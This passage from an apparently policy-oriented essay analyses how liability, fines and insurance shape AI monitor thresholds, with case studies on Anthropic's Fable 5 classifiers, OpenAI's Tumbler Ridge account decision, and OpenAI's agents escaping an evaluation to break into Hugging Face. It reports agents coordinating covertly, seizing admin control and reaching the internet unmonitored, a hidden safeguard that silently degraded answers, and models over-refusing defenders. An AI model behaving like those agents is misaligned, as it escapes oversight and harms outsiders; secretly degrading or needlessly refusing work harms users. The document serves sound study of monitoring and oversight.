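Let *q* be the share of misses that somebody traces to the operator and wins damages for. The operator's expected payment for a miss is then *q* times the damages, so it pays the full cost on average only if

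damages = harm ÷ q.

With *q* at 2%, damages for a $500,000 harm should be $25 million per traced miss. If courts award only $500,000, the operator pays an average of $10,000 per miss and picks a threshold of 3.57, the same as the operator with a 2% share. An operator can therefore have a 2% share even when the law makes it compensate every victim who wins a case.

Most maximum penalties for breaches of AI law are well below $25 million. The table is based on the generous assumption that the operator pays the maximum for every traced miss and nothing else. It counts one euro as one dollar.

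| Payment per traced miss | Expected cost per miss | Threshold the operator picks | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 (compensation alone) | $10,000 | 3.57 | 28% |
| $1 million (California's SB 53, per violation) | $20,000 | 3.34 | 37% |
| $3 million (New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation) | $60,000 | 2.97 | 51% |
| €15 million (EU AI Act, fixed ceiling) | $300,000 | 2.44 | 71% |
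| $25 million (harm ÷ q) | $500,000 | 2.27 | 77% |

The EU caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the cap exceeds €25 million once turnover passes about €830 million. For a much larger company, a fine at the cap could be far too high. If a company with a turnover of $20 billion were fined the full 3% for each traced miss, it would lower its threshold to 1.21. Its monitor would then raise about 114,000 false alarms a day, and the total cost of $5.9 million would exceed the cost of having no monitor.

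These laws punish companies for breaking duties, such as failing to report an incident or to follow a published framework, but none fines a company just for missing a detection. Even an operator that promised a 77% detection rate in its framework and secretly ran at 3.57 would save enough in two days to cover a $1 million fine.

Courts can go higher than these fines by awarding punitive damages, but the US Constitution limits such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above a single-digit ratio to compensation would be lawful. Punitive damages of nine times compensation would bring the total to $5 million per traced miss, including the compensation itself. That would move the threshold to 2.80, where the monitor would catch 58% of harmful cases. Reaching the full multiplier would require a ratio of 49 to 1. An earlier ruling, *BMW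 v. Gore* (1996), leaves room for higher ratios when an injury is hard to detect, and a miss by an AI monitor fits that description well.

A court would also have to estimate *q* without a count of the untraced misses. If it assumed 2% when the true share was 10%, the operator would overpay, lower its threshold to 1.73 and raise the total daily cost from $1.74 million to $2.60 million. If the true share were 0.4%, the threshold would be 2.80 and the total $2.24 million. Both totals are still lower than the $3.59 million under compensation alone.

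A tax could replace the multiplier. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only for the harm that never leads to a suit. In the example, the tax would be $490,000 for each expected miss. But the state would have to estimate the number of misses from planted test cases and a guess at the base rate. Liability doesn't need this estimate because it charges for harm that has already happened.

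Charging operators only for misses can also make them flag too much, as in the earlier example where false alarms mostly harmed users. A user who loses an account or an afternoon's work seldom has a claim worth taking to court. The damages multiplier therefore works best for monitors whose false alarms mostly harm the operator, such as those that watch its own agents.

### Strict liability or negligence

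Under strict liability, the operator pays for missed detections that are traced to it, however careful it was. A negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less than reasonable care, so a court has to decide what flagging threshold was reasonable.

American courts often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Lowering the threshold from 3.57 to 2.27 costs about $570,000 a day in extra false alarms and prevents about $2.4 million of harm, so an operator at 3.57 is negligent under this test.

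That calculation needs the monitor's error rates, the base rate and how much a false alarm harms users. The operator holds most of this evidence, and it can again reply that harm is rarer than its critics believe. The operator is at a disadvantage in hindsight, because jurors read one terrible conversation and none of the 11,600 harmless ones that a threshold of 2.27 would have flagged that day. If the court instead compared the operator with other companies, and they all used a threshold of 3.57, it might find that reasonable too.

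Negligence has one advantage over strict liability when damages are too low. An operator that meets the court's standard pays for no misses, so it has a strong incentive to comply. If the standard is 2.27 and a negligent operator must pay for all its traced misses, damages of about $5.4 million make compliance the cheaper choice. Strict liability would require damages of $25 million.

This advantage disappears if courts apply the rules of causation carefully. A threshold of 2.27 would also have missed a harmful conversation that scored 1.9, so setting the threshold at 3.57 didn't cause that miss. An operator that owes damages only for missed conversations scoring between 2.27 and 3.57 gains less by complying, so damages have to return to $25 million. The court would also need the score of each missed conversation, which the operator may not have kept.

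Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that people also engage in risky activities too much under a negligence rule, because they don't pay for the accidents that still happen when they take proper care. At 2.27, the monitor's misses still cost victims $1.16 million a day. Under negligence, an operator could profit from a feature that does more harm than it is worth, as long as its monitor meets the standard. Strict liability would make the operator count that harm as its own cost before launching the feature.

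In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability by comparing frontier AI to blasting and keeping tigers, where the law makes people pay for the damage even if they took every reasonable precaution. The comparison fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's server, but it fits a missed fraud less well because a human chose to commit the fraud, and courts have usually been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime.

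### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The best-known suits against an AI company over its monitoring concern a case that the monitor caught, so the dispute is about the escalation rule. OpenAI's system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, and the company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

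The complaints described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) allege that an internal safety team recommended telling law enforcement and that OpenAI's leaders overruled it. The plaintiffs disagree about how many employees wanted to call the police. The claim is that two reviewers did, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), while a victim's mother quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) said twelve did. OpenAI says in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* that the activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral because it showed neither an imminent and credible risk nor planning of serious physical harm.

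Victims and their families filed seven suits in April. Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that students and staff filed another 30 in September. The provincial government and the local school district also sued, and by November there were 41 suits. The claims include negligence and product liability.

OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss them all on 18 November. Infobae describes several defences:

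- OpenAI had no duty to warn the police. California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient threatens, but OpenAI says that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist.
- ChatGPT is an online service and not a product, so product liability doesn't apply.
- The First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with chatbots.

The company also argues that little in the account pointed to the attack. Starting in November 2025, use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, and none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

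The question of duty matters most for monitors. If a company has no legal duty to the victims of a user it has flagged, there are no damages to multiply. If it does have a duty, a jury will have to decide which flagged conversations a reasonable company reports, and its verdict will serve as a rough referral threshold for the industry. One family has asked the court to set part of the escalation rule directly. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, and Newsday reports that the suit on behalf of Maya Gebala, an injured student, seeks an order requiring OpenAI to ban anyone whose account it has deactivated for violent misuse.

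Where a case is tried could determine how much an operator pays for a missed detection. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports OpenAI's argument that the cases belong in British Columbia because they depend on the province's police, schools and firearms law. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province disagrees, saying that the most important evidence, including OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States. The families' lawyers say that Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and that parents of wrongfully killed children can usually recover nothing in British Columbia. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing for 17 December.

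In California, by contrast, the lawyer Jay Edelson expects to ask the jury for at least a billion dollars. US regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so eight deaths come to about $104 million, not counting injuries. By the formula above, a billion dollars would be about right if one in ten such misses led to a judgment.

On 3 December the judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to keep them sealed, but she allowed only narrow redactions, such as for advice on making weapons. The plaintiffs also want all of OpenAI's internal documents about the decision not to call the police. None of the state AI laws requires a company to publish how it handled a flag. A lawsuit can reveal this, but only after people have died.

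### The incentive not to look

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a strong argument because a flag exists. In a separate case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that monitors less can more often argue that it could not have known.

Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* describes a similar claim in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged his messages without meaningful intervention. Edelson represents the family and the allegation is unproven, but it shows how a plaintiff can use a monitor's flags against its operator.

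If courts held operators liable only for harm that they had flagged and then dismissed, operators would owe more as their detection improved. Suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss one true flag in five. At a threshold of 2.27, the monitor flags 7.7 harmful cases a day and the reviewers dismiss about 1.5 of them. At 3.57, they dismiss about 0.6, and with no monitor they dismiss none. The operator could cut its liability by more than half by raising its threshold, even as the number of victims rose. To avoid this, the law has to make operators liable for the harmful cases they never flagged as well as those they flagged and dismissed.

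Even strict liability gives operators a reason to keep poor records. If deleting logs early cut the share of misses that victims could trace from 2% to 1%, an operator facing damages of $25 million would raise its threshold from 2.27 to 2.50 and pay less for each miss. A court can counter this by presuming that missing records would have helped the victim.

Operators take a similar risk if they write down how many false alarms they would accept to prevent a death. Doing so is sensible, but a plaintiff could use the record as evidence against them. The Tumbler Ridge complaints compare OpenAI with Ford, which kept selling its Pinto in the 1970s despite knowing its fuel tank was dangerous. A jury in one Pinto case awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

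A safe harbour, meaning a legal promise of reduced liability for companies that meet a stated standard, could reduce the legal risk operators take when they look for missed detections. The standard might require them to randomly sample unflagged traffic, keep logs for several years and achieve a passing score on hidden test cases.

But companies tend to do only what a safe harbour requires. Suppose an operator faces full damages and sets its threshold at 2.27, where its total bill is $1.74 million a day. If the law offers complete protection at 3.04, the operator can raise its threshold to that level and pay only about $59,000 for false alarms. The monitor then catches 48% of harmful cases instead of 77%. Someone has to set the standard correctly, which is the same problem a regulator faces. A safer version would protect only the operator's records and leave it liable for the harm. For example,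 the law could stop plaintiffs from using an operator's own search for misses to justify punitive damages.

### Harm too large for anyone to pay

The multiplier works only if the operator can pay the award. A startup with assets of $5 million can't lose more than that, so if *q* is 2%, it treats each miss as costing $100,000. It chooses a threshold of 2.80 and catches 58% of harmful cases. The same limit applies to the largest companies if a catastrophe would cost more than they own, and one that killed enough people might also leave no working court to hear the case.

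In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers in advance for disasters they could not fully pay for. Suppose agents that escape into other companies' servers cause one $1 trillion catastrophe for every 1,000 minor break-ins, and the developer could pay only $10 billion of it. Spreading the other $990 billion over the 1,000 break-ins adds $990 million to the damages for each, which gives the developer a reason to catch even minor escapes. However, a court would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 ratio without having seen a single catastrophe.

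Another risk is that companies would prevent the minor break-ins without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and wants courts to base punitive damages on how closely the two risks are correlated. The award should be large if the precautions that would have stopped a break-in also reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and small if the developer could have stopped it with a patch that does nothing about more capable agents. A monitor's miss would probably deserve larger punitive damages if it was caused by a generally high threshold than if it was caused by a typing error in a filter.

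### How insurers could set thresholds

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when injurers can't pay damages. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, summarises his framework as strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. A small company with a harmless product would then need little insurance.

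An insurer that had to pay $25 million for each traced miss would expect about 17 claims a year, worth $423 million, at a threshold of 2.27, and about 52 claims, worth $1.3 billion, at a threshold of 3.57. If it based the premium on expected claims, an operator that chose 2.27 over 3.57 would save nearly $900 million a year in premiums and spend about $210 million more on false alarms.

If the insurer couldn't observe the threshold, it would have to charge the same premium either way, and the operator would save the $210 million by staying at 3.57. Insurers could reduce this moral hazard by using the same test and notice terms as a threshold clause, refusing claims if the operator switched the monitor off, and making the operator pay the first part of each loss.

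Insurance can't correct damages that are too low, though. If courts awarded only $500,000 per traced miss, moving from 3.57 to 2.27 would save the insurer about $18 million a year. That is far less than the extra false alarms would cost, so the insurer would have no reason to ask for the change.

Nuclear power is the main precedent for compulsory insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes to a shared pool, which brings the total coverage to about $16 billion. Each company therefore has a stake in the safety of the others' reactors. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to inspect one another's monitors, because they would help pay for a rival's missed detections.

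The nuclear precedent gives less support to relying on liability alone, because the act caps what the industry owes and a federal regulator sets detailed safety rules for every reactor. Victims of an accident that exceeded the cap would depend on Congress for further compensation. Nuclear insurers also cover a small number of similar plants that change slowly, while an AI developer may replace its monitor several times during one policy.

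Many insurers have so far moved away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. An exclusion may give a rich operator more reason to catch harm, since the company pays for misses itself, but it leaves victims with nobody to collect from if the operator is poor.

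A few specialists have done the opposite. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard's controls include keeping logs and flagging high-risk outputs for human review. An auditor can confirm that a company has such a control without learning what share of harmful cases it catches, so a certificate is weak evidence of how well the threshold is set unless the tests behind it measure that share.

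Armilla, which sells insurance backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, offers something closer to a threshold clause. Its policies can pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Applied to a monitor, such a policy could pay if the detection rate on hidden test cases fell from 77% to 67%, even if no victim had come forward. The insurer would lose money as soon as the monitor got worse, so it would have a reason to keep testing it.

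## Do operators left to themselves miss too much?

The case for taking the threshold away from operators depends on the factual claim that they let too much harm through when they set it themselves. The earlier arithmetic can't settle whether this is true, because it predicts that operators will flag too little where strangers suffer the misses and too much where users suffer the false alarms, and most operators face some of both.

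Three cases have enough public detail to examine: the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Neither company has published both the false-positive and false-negative rates for the monitors involved. The cases can therefore show which kind of error a company accepted more readily, but not how far its threshold was from the best one.

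### Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation as it happens for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and requests for distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers). When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

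Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the cyber classifiers to flag some requests it knew were probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" much larger than at any earlier launch, and in the month before release it doubled the number of staff working on the problem. In biology and chemistry, most requests of any kind fell back. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and conceded that they were "still stricter than would be ideal".

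The 5% figure is per session, so it isn't comparable with the false-positive rates in the running example, which are per interaction. If a session contained ten requests and each had an independent 0.5% chance of a flag, about 4.9% of sessions would contain at least one flag. The average also hides large differences between users. Somebody drafting emails might never see a fallback, while a biologist might see one in every session.

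A wide margin may be reasonable. An answer from a weaker model is less of a nuisance than a refusal, and less disruptive false alarms justify a lower threshold. A miss that helped somebody build a biological weapon would also cost far more than the $500,000 in the running example.

The margin also served Anthropic's own interests. The company says that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months, so accepting the false alarms let it launch earlier. Distillation hurts Anthropic directly because it helps competitors. A catastrophe traced to its newest model could have ruined the company. The launch is good evidence that an operator will over-flag when a miss would be disastrous and easy to trace, but it is little evidence of how an operator will handle frauds that nobody would connect to the model.

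### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Users were not told when one of the launch safeguards took effect. If Fable 5 identified a request as an attempt to develop advanced language models, it limited the usefulness of its answer. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, and many users objected. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that by 11 June the company had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

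People can probe a visible safeguard to learn where its boundary lies, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, and Anthropic said that hiding this one had let the company launch quickly with "very few false positives". Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off, because users should know what safeguards are in place and why.

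Hiding the safeguard also removed a check on the claim about false positives. A user who gets a worse answer without a notice can't tell a false alarm from an ordinary bad answer, so can't report it. The operator then can't use complaints to count its false alarms, just as it can't count misses that nobody notices.

### From the export controls to fewer flags

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for vetted partners. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals, and because Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

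Anthropic disputes that the bypass was a serious miss. It says the technique reached only into the safety margin, and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the report's only demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, the wide margin worked as intended, because an attacker who got past the boundary still hadn't reached the most dangerous material. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in this reading while its main product was off the market. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

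The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

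The next changes instead reduced how often the safeguards intervened. On 7 August Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. On 1 September the company released Fable 5.1, with which some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Customers had been pressing for fewer interventions. The founder of one software company told Axios that the interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

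| Date in 2026 | Change | Published effect on flags | Published evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with a wide margin | Under 5% of sessions affected | One partner's test found no compliance with harmful single-turn cyber requests |
| 30 June | New cyber classifier announced | More harmless coding requests flagged, no figure | Over 99% of attempts with one known technique blocked |
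| 7 August | New biology classifier | Biology fallbacks down about 85% | Still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, no figure |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Cyber interventions down roughly 60% for some users | None in Axios' account |

### Better classifier or looser threshold?

An operator can cut its flags by 85% in two ways, with opposite implications for safety. In the running example, raising the threshold from 2.27 to 2.92 would cut false alarms by 85%, but the monitor would catch 53% of harmful interactions instead of 77%. The operator could instead improve the monitor until harmful interactions scored 3.65 on average rather than 3. With the threshold also raised to 2.92, the improved monitor would produce 85% fewer false alarms and still catch 77% of harmful interactions.

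Anthropic's biology update seems to have both improved the classifier and moved the boundary for what it flags. The company rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless content, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data, all of which could improve its scores. It also says the boundary has moved, so the classifier now lets through many requests that used to fall within the safety margin. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back.

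How much detection such a move loses depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose a biology classifier with the same two bell curves starts out flagging 90% of harmless questions and practically every harmful one. If the operator then raises the threshold enough to cut those false alarms by 85%, the classifier still catches 97% of harmful questions. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so the real change could have lost similarly little detection. Even so, a rise in misses from almost none to 3% could matter a great deal if one missed question led to a weapon.

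In its August post, Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on the content it is meant to catch. "Generally" could mean 99% or 80%, and the post doesn't give miss rates on the same harmful test cases before and after the update, which would show whether the classifier now misses more.

The other published tests are informative but narrower. The June figure of over 99% is the detection rate for a single technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to block. In an outside partner's test at launch, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn cyber requests, even when the partner added any of 30 public techniques for evading safeguards. But a determined attacker can also use longer conversations and unpublished techniques. An external bug bounty of over 1,000 hours found no universal bypass (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour),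 although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic also reports internal and external attempts to break the cyber safeguards.

These results make it unlikely that Fable 5 was badly under-protected against known cyber methods at launch. The tests were done before the August and September changes, so they can't show whether those changes went too far.

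Flagging less could also be right even if the monitor misses somewhat more harmful requests. Anthropic called its launch settings too strict, so loosening them isn't a sign of carelessness. It has also partly avoided the trade-off by using different safeguards for different people. Vetted cyber defenders can use Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. If vetting works, harmful requests are rarer in that group, so the best flagging threshold for it is higher.

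### Tumbler Ridge: the account that OpenAI flagged

OpenAI's monitor flagged the attacker's account eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which also injured about 25 people according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", which it required before referring a user to the police.

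The score threshold therefore worked, and the outcome depended on the escalation rule. A regulator that required OpenAI's monitor to catch 99% of violent users would have counted this account as a successful detection.

The rule has since changed, and a user may now count as an imminent risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered the account today. Part of the revision probably came before the shooting, because she dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", although several news reports, including Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*, presented the change as a response to the shooting. If so, the new rule may have been in place while the old decision stood, and a second look at accounts closed under the old rule could have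 mattered, but her letter doesn't mention one.

OpenAI's systems also missed Van Rootselaar's second account. The company tries to detect people who open new accounts after a ban, but it discovered this one only after the police released Van Rootselaar's name. O'Leary promised to strengthen that detection system and to periodically reassess the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use to detect potential violence.

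By OpenAI's own later standard, its 2025 rule was too strict. That admission is significant, but the company made it knowing what the user went on to do. A reviewer in June 2025 saw an account with violent content and had to compare it with similar accounts, nearly all of which presumably belonged to people who never hurt anyone. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar accounts it closed that year, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers missed an exceptional case or handled a typical one as usual. It is also uncertain whether the police would have prevented the attack.

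### The privacy case against a lower bar

Referring more accounts means sending more harmless people's conversations to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people talk to ChatGPT about violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons. Some are frightened of somebody else, and some are in distress. OpenAI can restore a banned account on appeal, but nobody can undo a police visit, and a visit to a person in crisis can go badly.

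Because future attackers are rare, a looser test for referring accounts to the police can add many harmless people for each additional attacker it catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers ban 1,000 accounts a month for violent content and that one of them belongs to a future attacker. Under a strict test that requires a target, means and timing, reviewers refer 20 accounts, with a 30% chance that the attacker is among them. Under a flexible test, they refer 200, with a 70% chance. On average, the flexible test adds about 450 harmless people for each additional attacker referred.

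That could still be worthwhile. By the earlier estimate, an attack that kills eight people costs $104 million. If the police stopped every attacker they heard about, the flexible test would do more good than harm as long as each unnecessary referral did less than about $230,000 of harm. If they stopped one in ten, the limit would be $23,000. If they stopped one in ten and only one banned account in 100,000 belonged to a future attacker, the limit would be about $230, and many people would say a police visit over something they wrote in private does more harm than that.

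If users expect that mentioning a violent thought will bring the police, some will stop mentioning such thoughts. They could then miss the referrals that ChatGPT gives users in distress, to crisis lines and, in serious cases, emergency services, and the monitor would have less to detect. The most dangerous users may be the first to stop, in which case the detection rate would fall as the reporting rule became stricter.

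OpenAI tries to limit the intrusion by having trained staff review flags in context, restricting their access to user data, and reserving deeper investigation for a few cases. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. But expert judgment may not add much precision, given the earlier finding that clinicians predicted patients' violence modestly better than chance at best.

The privacy argument also serves OpenAI's interests, because each referral takes staff time and a company known for calling the police could lose customers. Its preference for a high referral threshold is therefore weak evidence that users would choose the same one. The Canadian government, which has to answer to victims as well as users, regarded the failure to report as a mistake and threatened to regulate chatbots, according to Engadget.

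### Hugging Face: no monitor on the riskiest tests

When its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which read an AI's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The monitors covered many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that they didn't run on the evaluations involved in the incident. OpenAI says it had focused monitoring on the workloads it considered most dangerous.

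That judgment looks odd in hindsight. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from doing this. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the secret message board they used to coordinate the attack.

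OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that block hacking, since it wanted to measure how well the model could hack. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts staff, which would have let the agents attack their assigned software and warned OpenAI when they attacked something else.

False alarms do little to justify the gap either. In the running example, nearly every flag is false because only one interaction in 100,000 is harmful. If one evaluation run in 100 involved an escape attempt, about 94% of the same monitor's flags would be true at a threshold of 3.57. Harmless behaviour in a hacking test also looks suspicious, so the false-positive rate would probably be higher. Even if it were ten times as high, more than 60% of flags would be true.

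The gap OpenAI left looks more like the result of a mistaken belief about where the danger lay than a calculated decision to save money while others bore the harm. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and the incident led to a long pause in some of its training, so a company that foresaw this would have wanted a monitor for selfish reasons. Still, a company that expected to pay for harm to outsiders might have checked that belief more carefully.

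The outside review of OpenAI's coding-agent monitor suggests that the gap wasn't unique. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, tested the version in use before the incident. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the coding traffic the monitor was meant to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July. That would lower the detection rate by only a tenth if harmful cases were spread evenly, but by much more if an agent learned which activity went unreviewed.

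### The alerts that people received

OpenAI wasn't entirely without warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
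- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using an internal software store, Artifactory, as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

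The breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July, two weeks after the 27 June alert. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

The 27 June alert is the closest parallel to Tumbler Ridge. A detector worked, and people correctly identified the cause but decided it didn't justify the next step. Perhaps the alert seemed routine because the agents were supposed to be hacking something. The responders had established that the alert was real, so OpenAI's later 30-minute rule would have required them to pause the run if OpenAI had ranked the alert as severe.

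OpenAI's account of these decisions has had little outside scrutiny. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the attack, spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the period from 7 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that their report focuses on how the agents collaborated. The on-call team's decision to let the run continue falls outside that focus, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

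### What the replay can show

In OpenAI's replay of the July attack, its new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that the alert would have given staff time to intervene before the agents reached external services.

OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The replay still suggests that the agents left enough evidence in their reasoning and actions for a monitor to recognise, which wasn't guaranteed because agents can sometimes hide what they are doing. It also strengthens the case that missing coverage mattered more than a badly set threshold.

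But the replay overstates how well the system would have done against an unfamiliar attack, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved. A fairer test would use escapes that the people tuning the monitor had never seen, along with a large sample of harmless runs to measure how many false alarms the same settings produce. OpenAI hasn't published a false-alarm figure for the replay, which even a monitor that flagged every run would have passed.

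The replay also ends with the alert, so it can't show how a tired engineer would have responded on a Thursday night. The response on 27 June suggests that an early alert doesn't guarantee an early stop.

### Which errors come to light

Users noticed Fable 5's false alarms at once and complained. Anthropic reversed the hidden safeguard within days and cut biology fallbacks within two months. People could complain about a harmful request that Fable 5 answered only if the harm became visible and somebody traced it back. The public learned of OpenAI's two failures because eight people died and Hugging Face detected an intruder.

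In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure miss rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. An operator in that position gets frequent evidence that its threshold is too low but only occasional evidence that it is too high. Even a company that cared equally about false positives and misses could therefore drift towards flagging too little.

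This bias makes dramatic failures hard to interpret. They are the cases that become public, and even the best threshold produces some. In the running example, suppose an outsider considers thresholds of 2.27 and 3.57 equally likely, and one miss in 100 becomes public. At least one public miss would occur in about 51% of months at 2.27 and 89% of months at 3.57. Hearing of one this month should raise the outsider's probability for the higher threshold only from 50% to about 64%. The absence of any disaster publicly traced to Fable 5's looser biology settings is also weak evidence that they are safe, since such a disaster would be rare and slow to emerge under looser or stricter settings.

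Public reports of successes are selective too. OpenAI chose to describe the September escape it caught, and had little reason to publicise an embarrassing near miss.

Some of the harm from over-flagging is just as hard to see. According to Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm*, commercial AI models refused to analyse the attackers' commands when Hugging Face's staff were responding to the attack. The defenders were met with excessive caution in an incident where the attacking side had no monitor. A biologist can report that Fable 5 blocked a question, but nobody can report that a treatment came a year later as a result.

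The evidence doesn't show that operators generally flag too little. Anthropic says it chose to flag too much at launch, before the government had imposed any controls. There is stronger evidence that operators monitor and escalate too little. OpenAI later adopted rules that would have changed its decisions on both the Tumbler Ridge account and the ExploitGym runs. Hindsight makes those decisions look worse than they were, but it can't fully explain why OpenAI failed to monitor agents that it had trained to be persistent, run without their safeguards and told to hack.

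## Does outside pressure improve detection or only add alarms?

If operators monitor and escalate too little, fines, orders and lawsuits could push them to do more. But an operator under pressure can also raise more flags without stopping more harm. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 led to a new Anthropic classifier that blocked the reported technique but also interrupted harmless coding more often. AI operators have faced few such orders, but banks have run automated monitors under legal pressure for decades, and prosecutions have made public some of their internal memos about thresholds.

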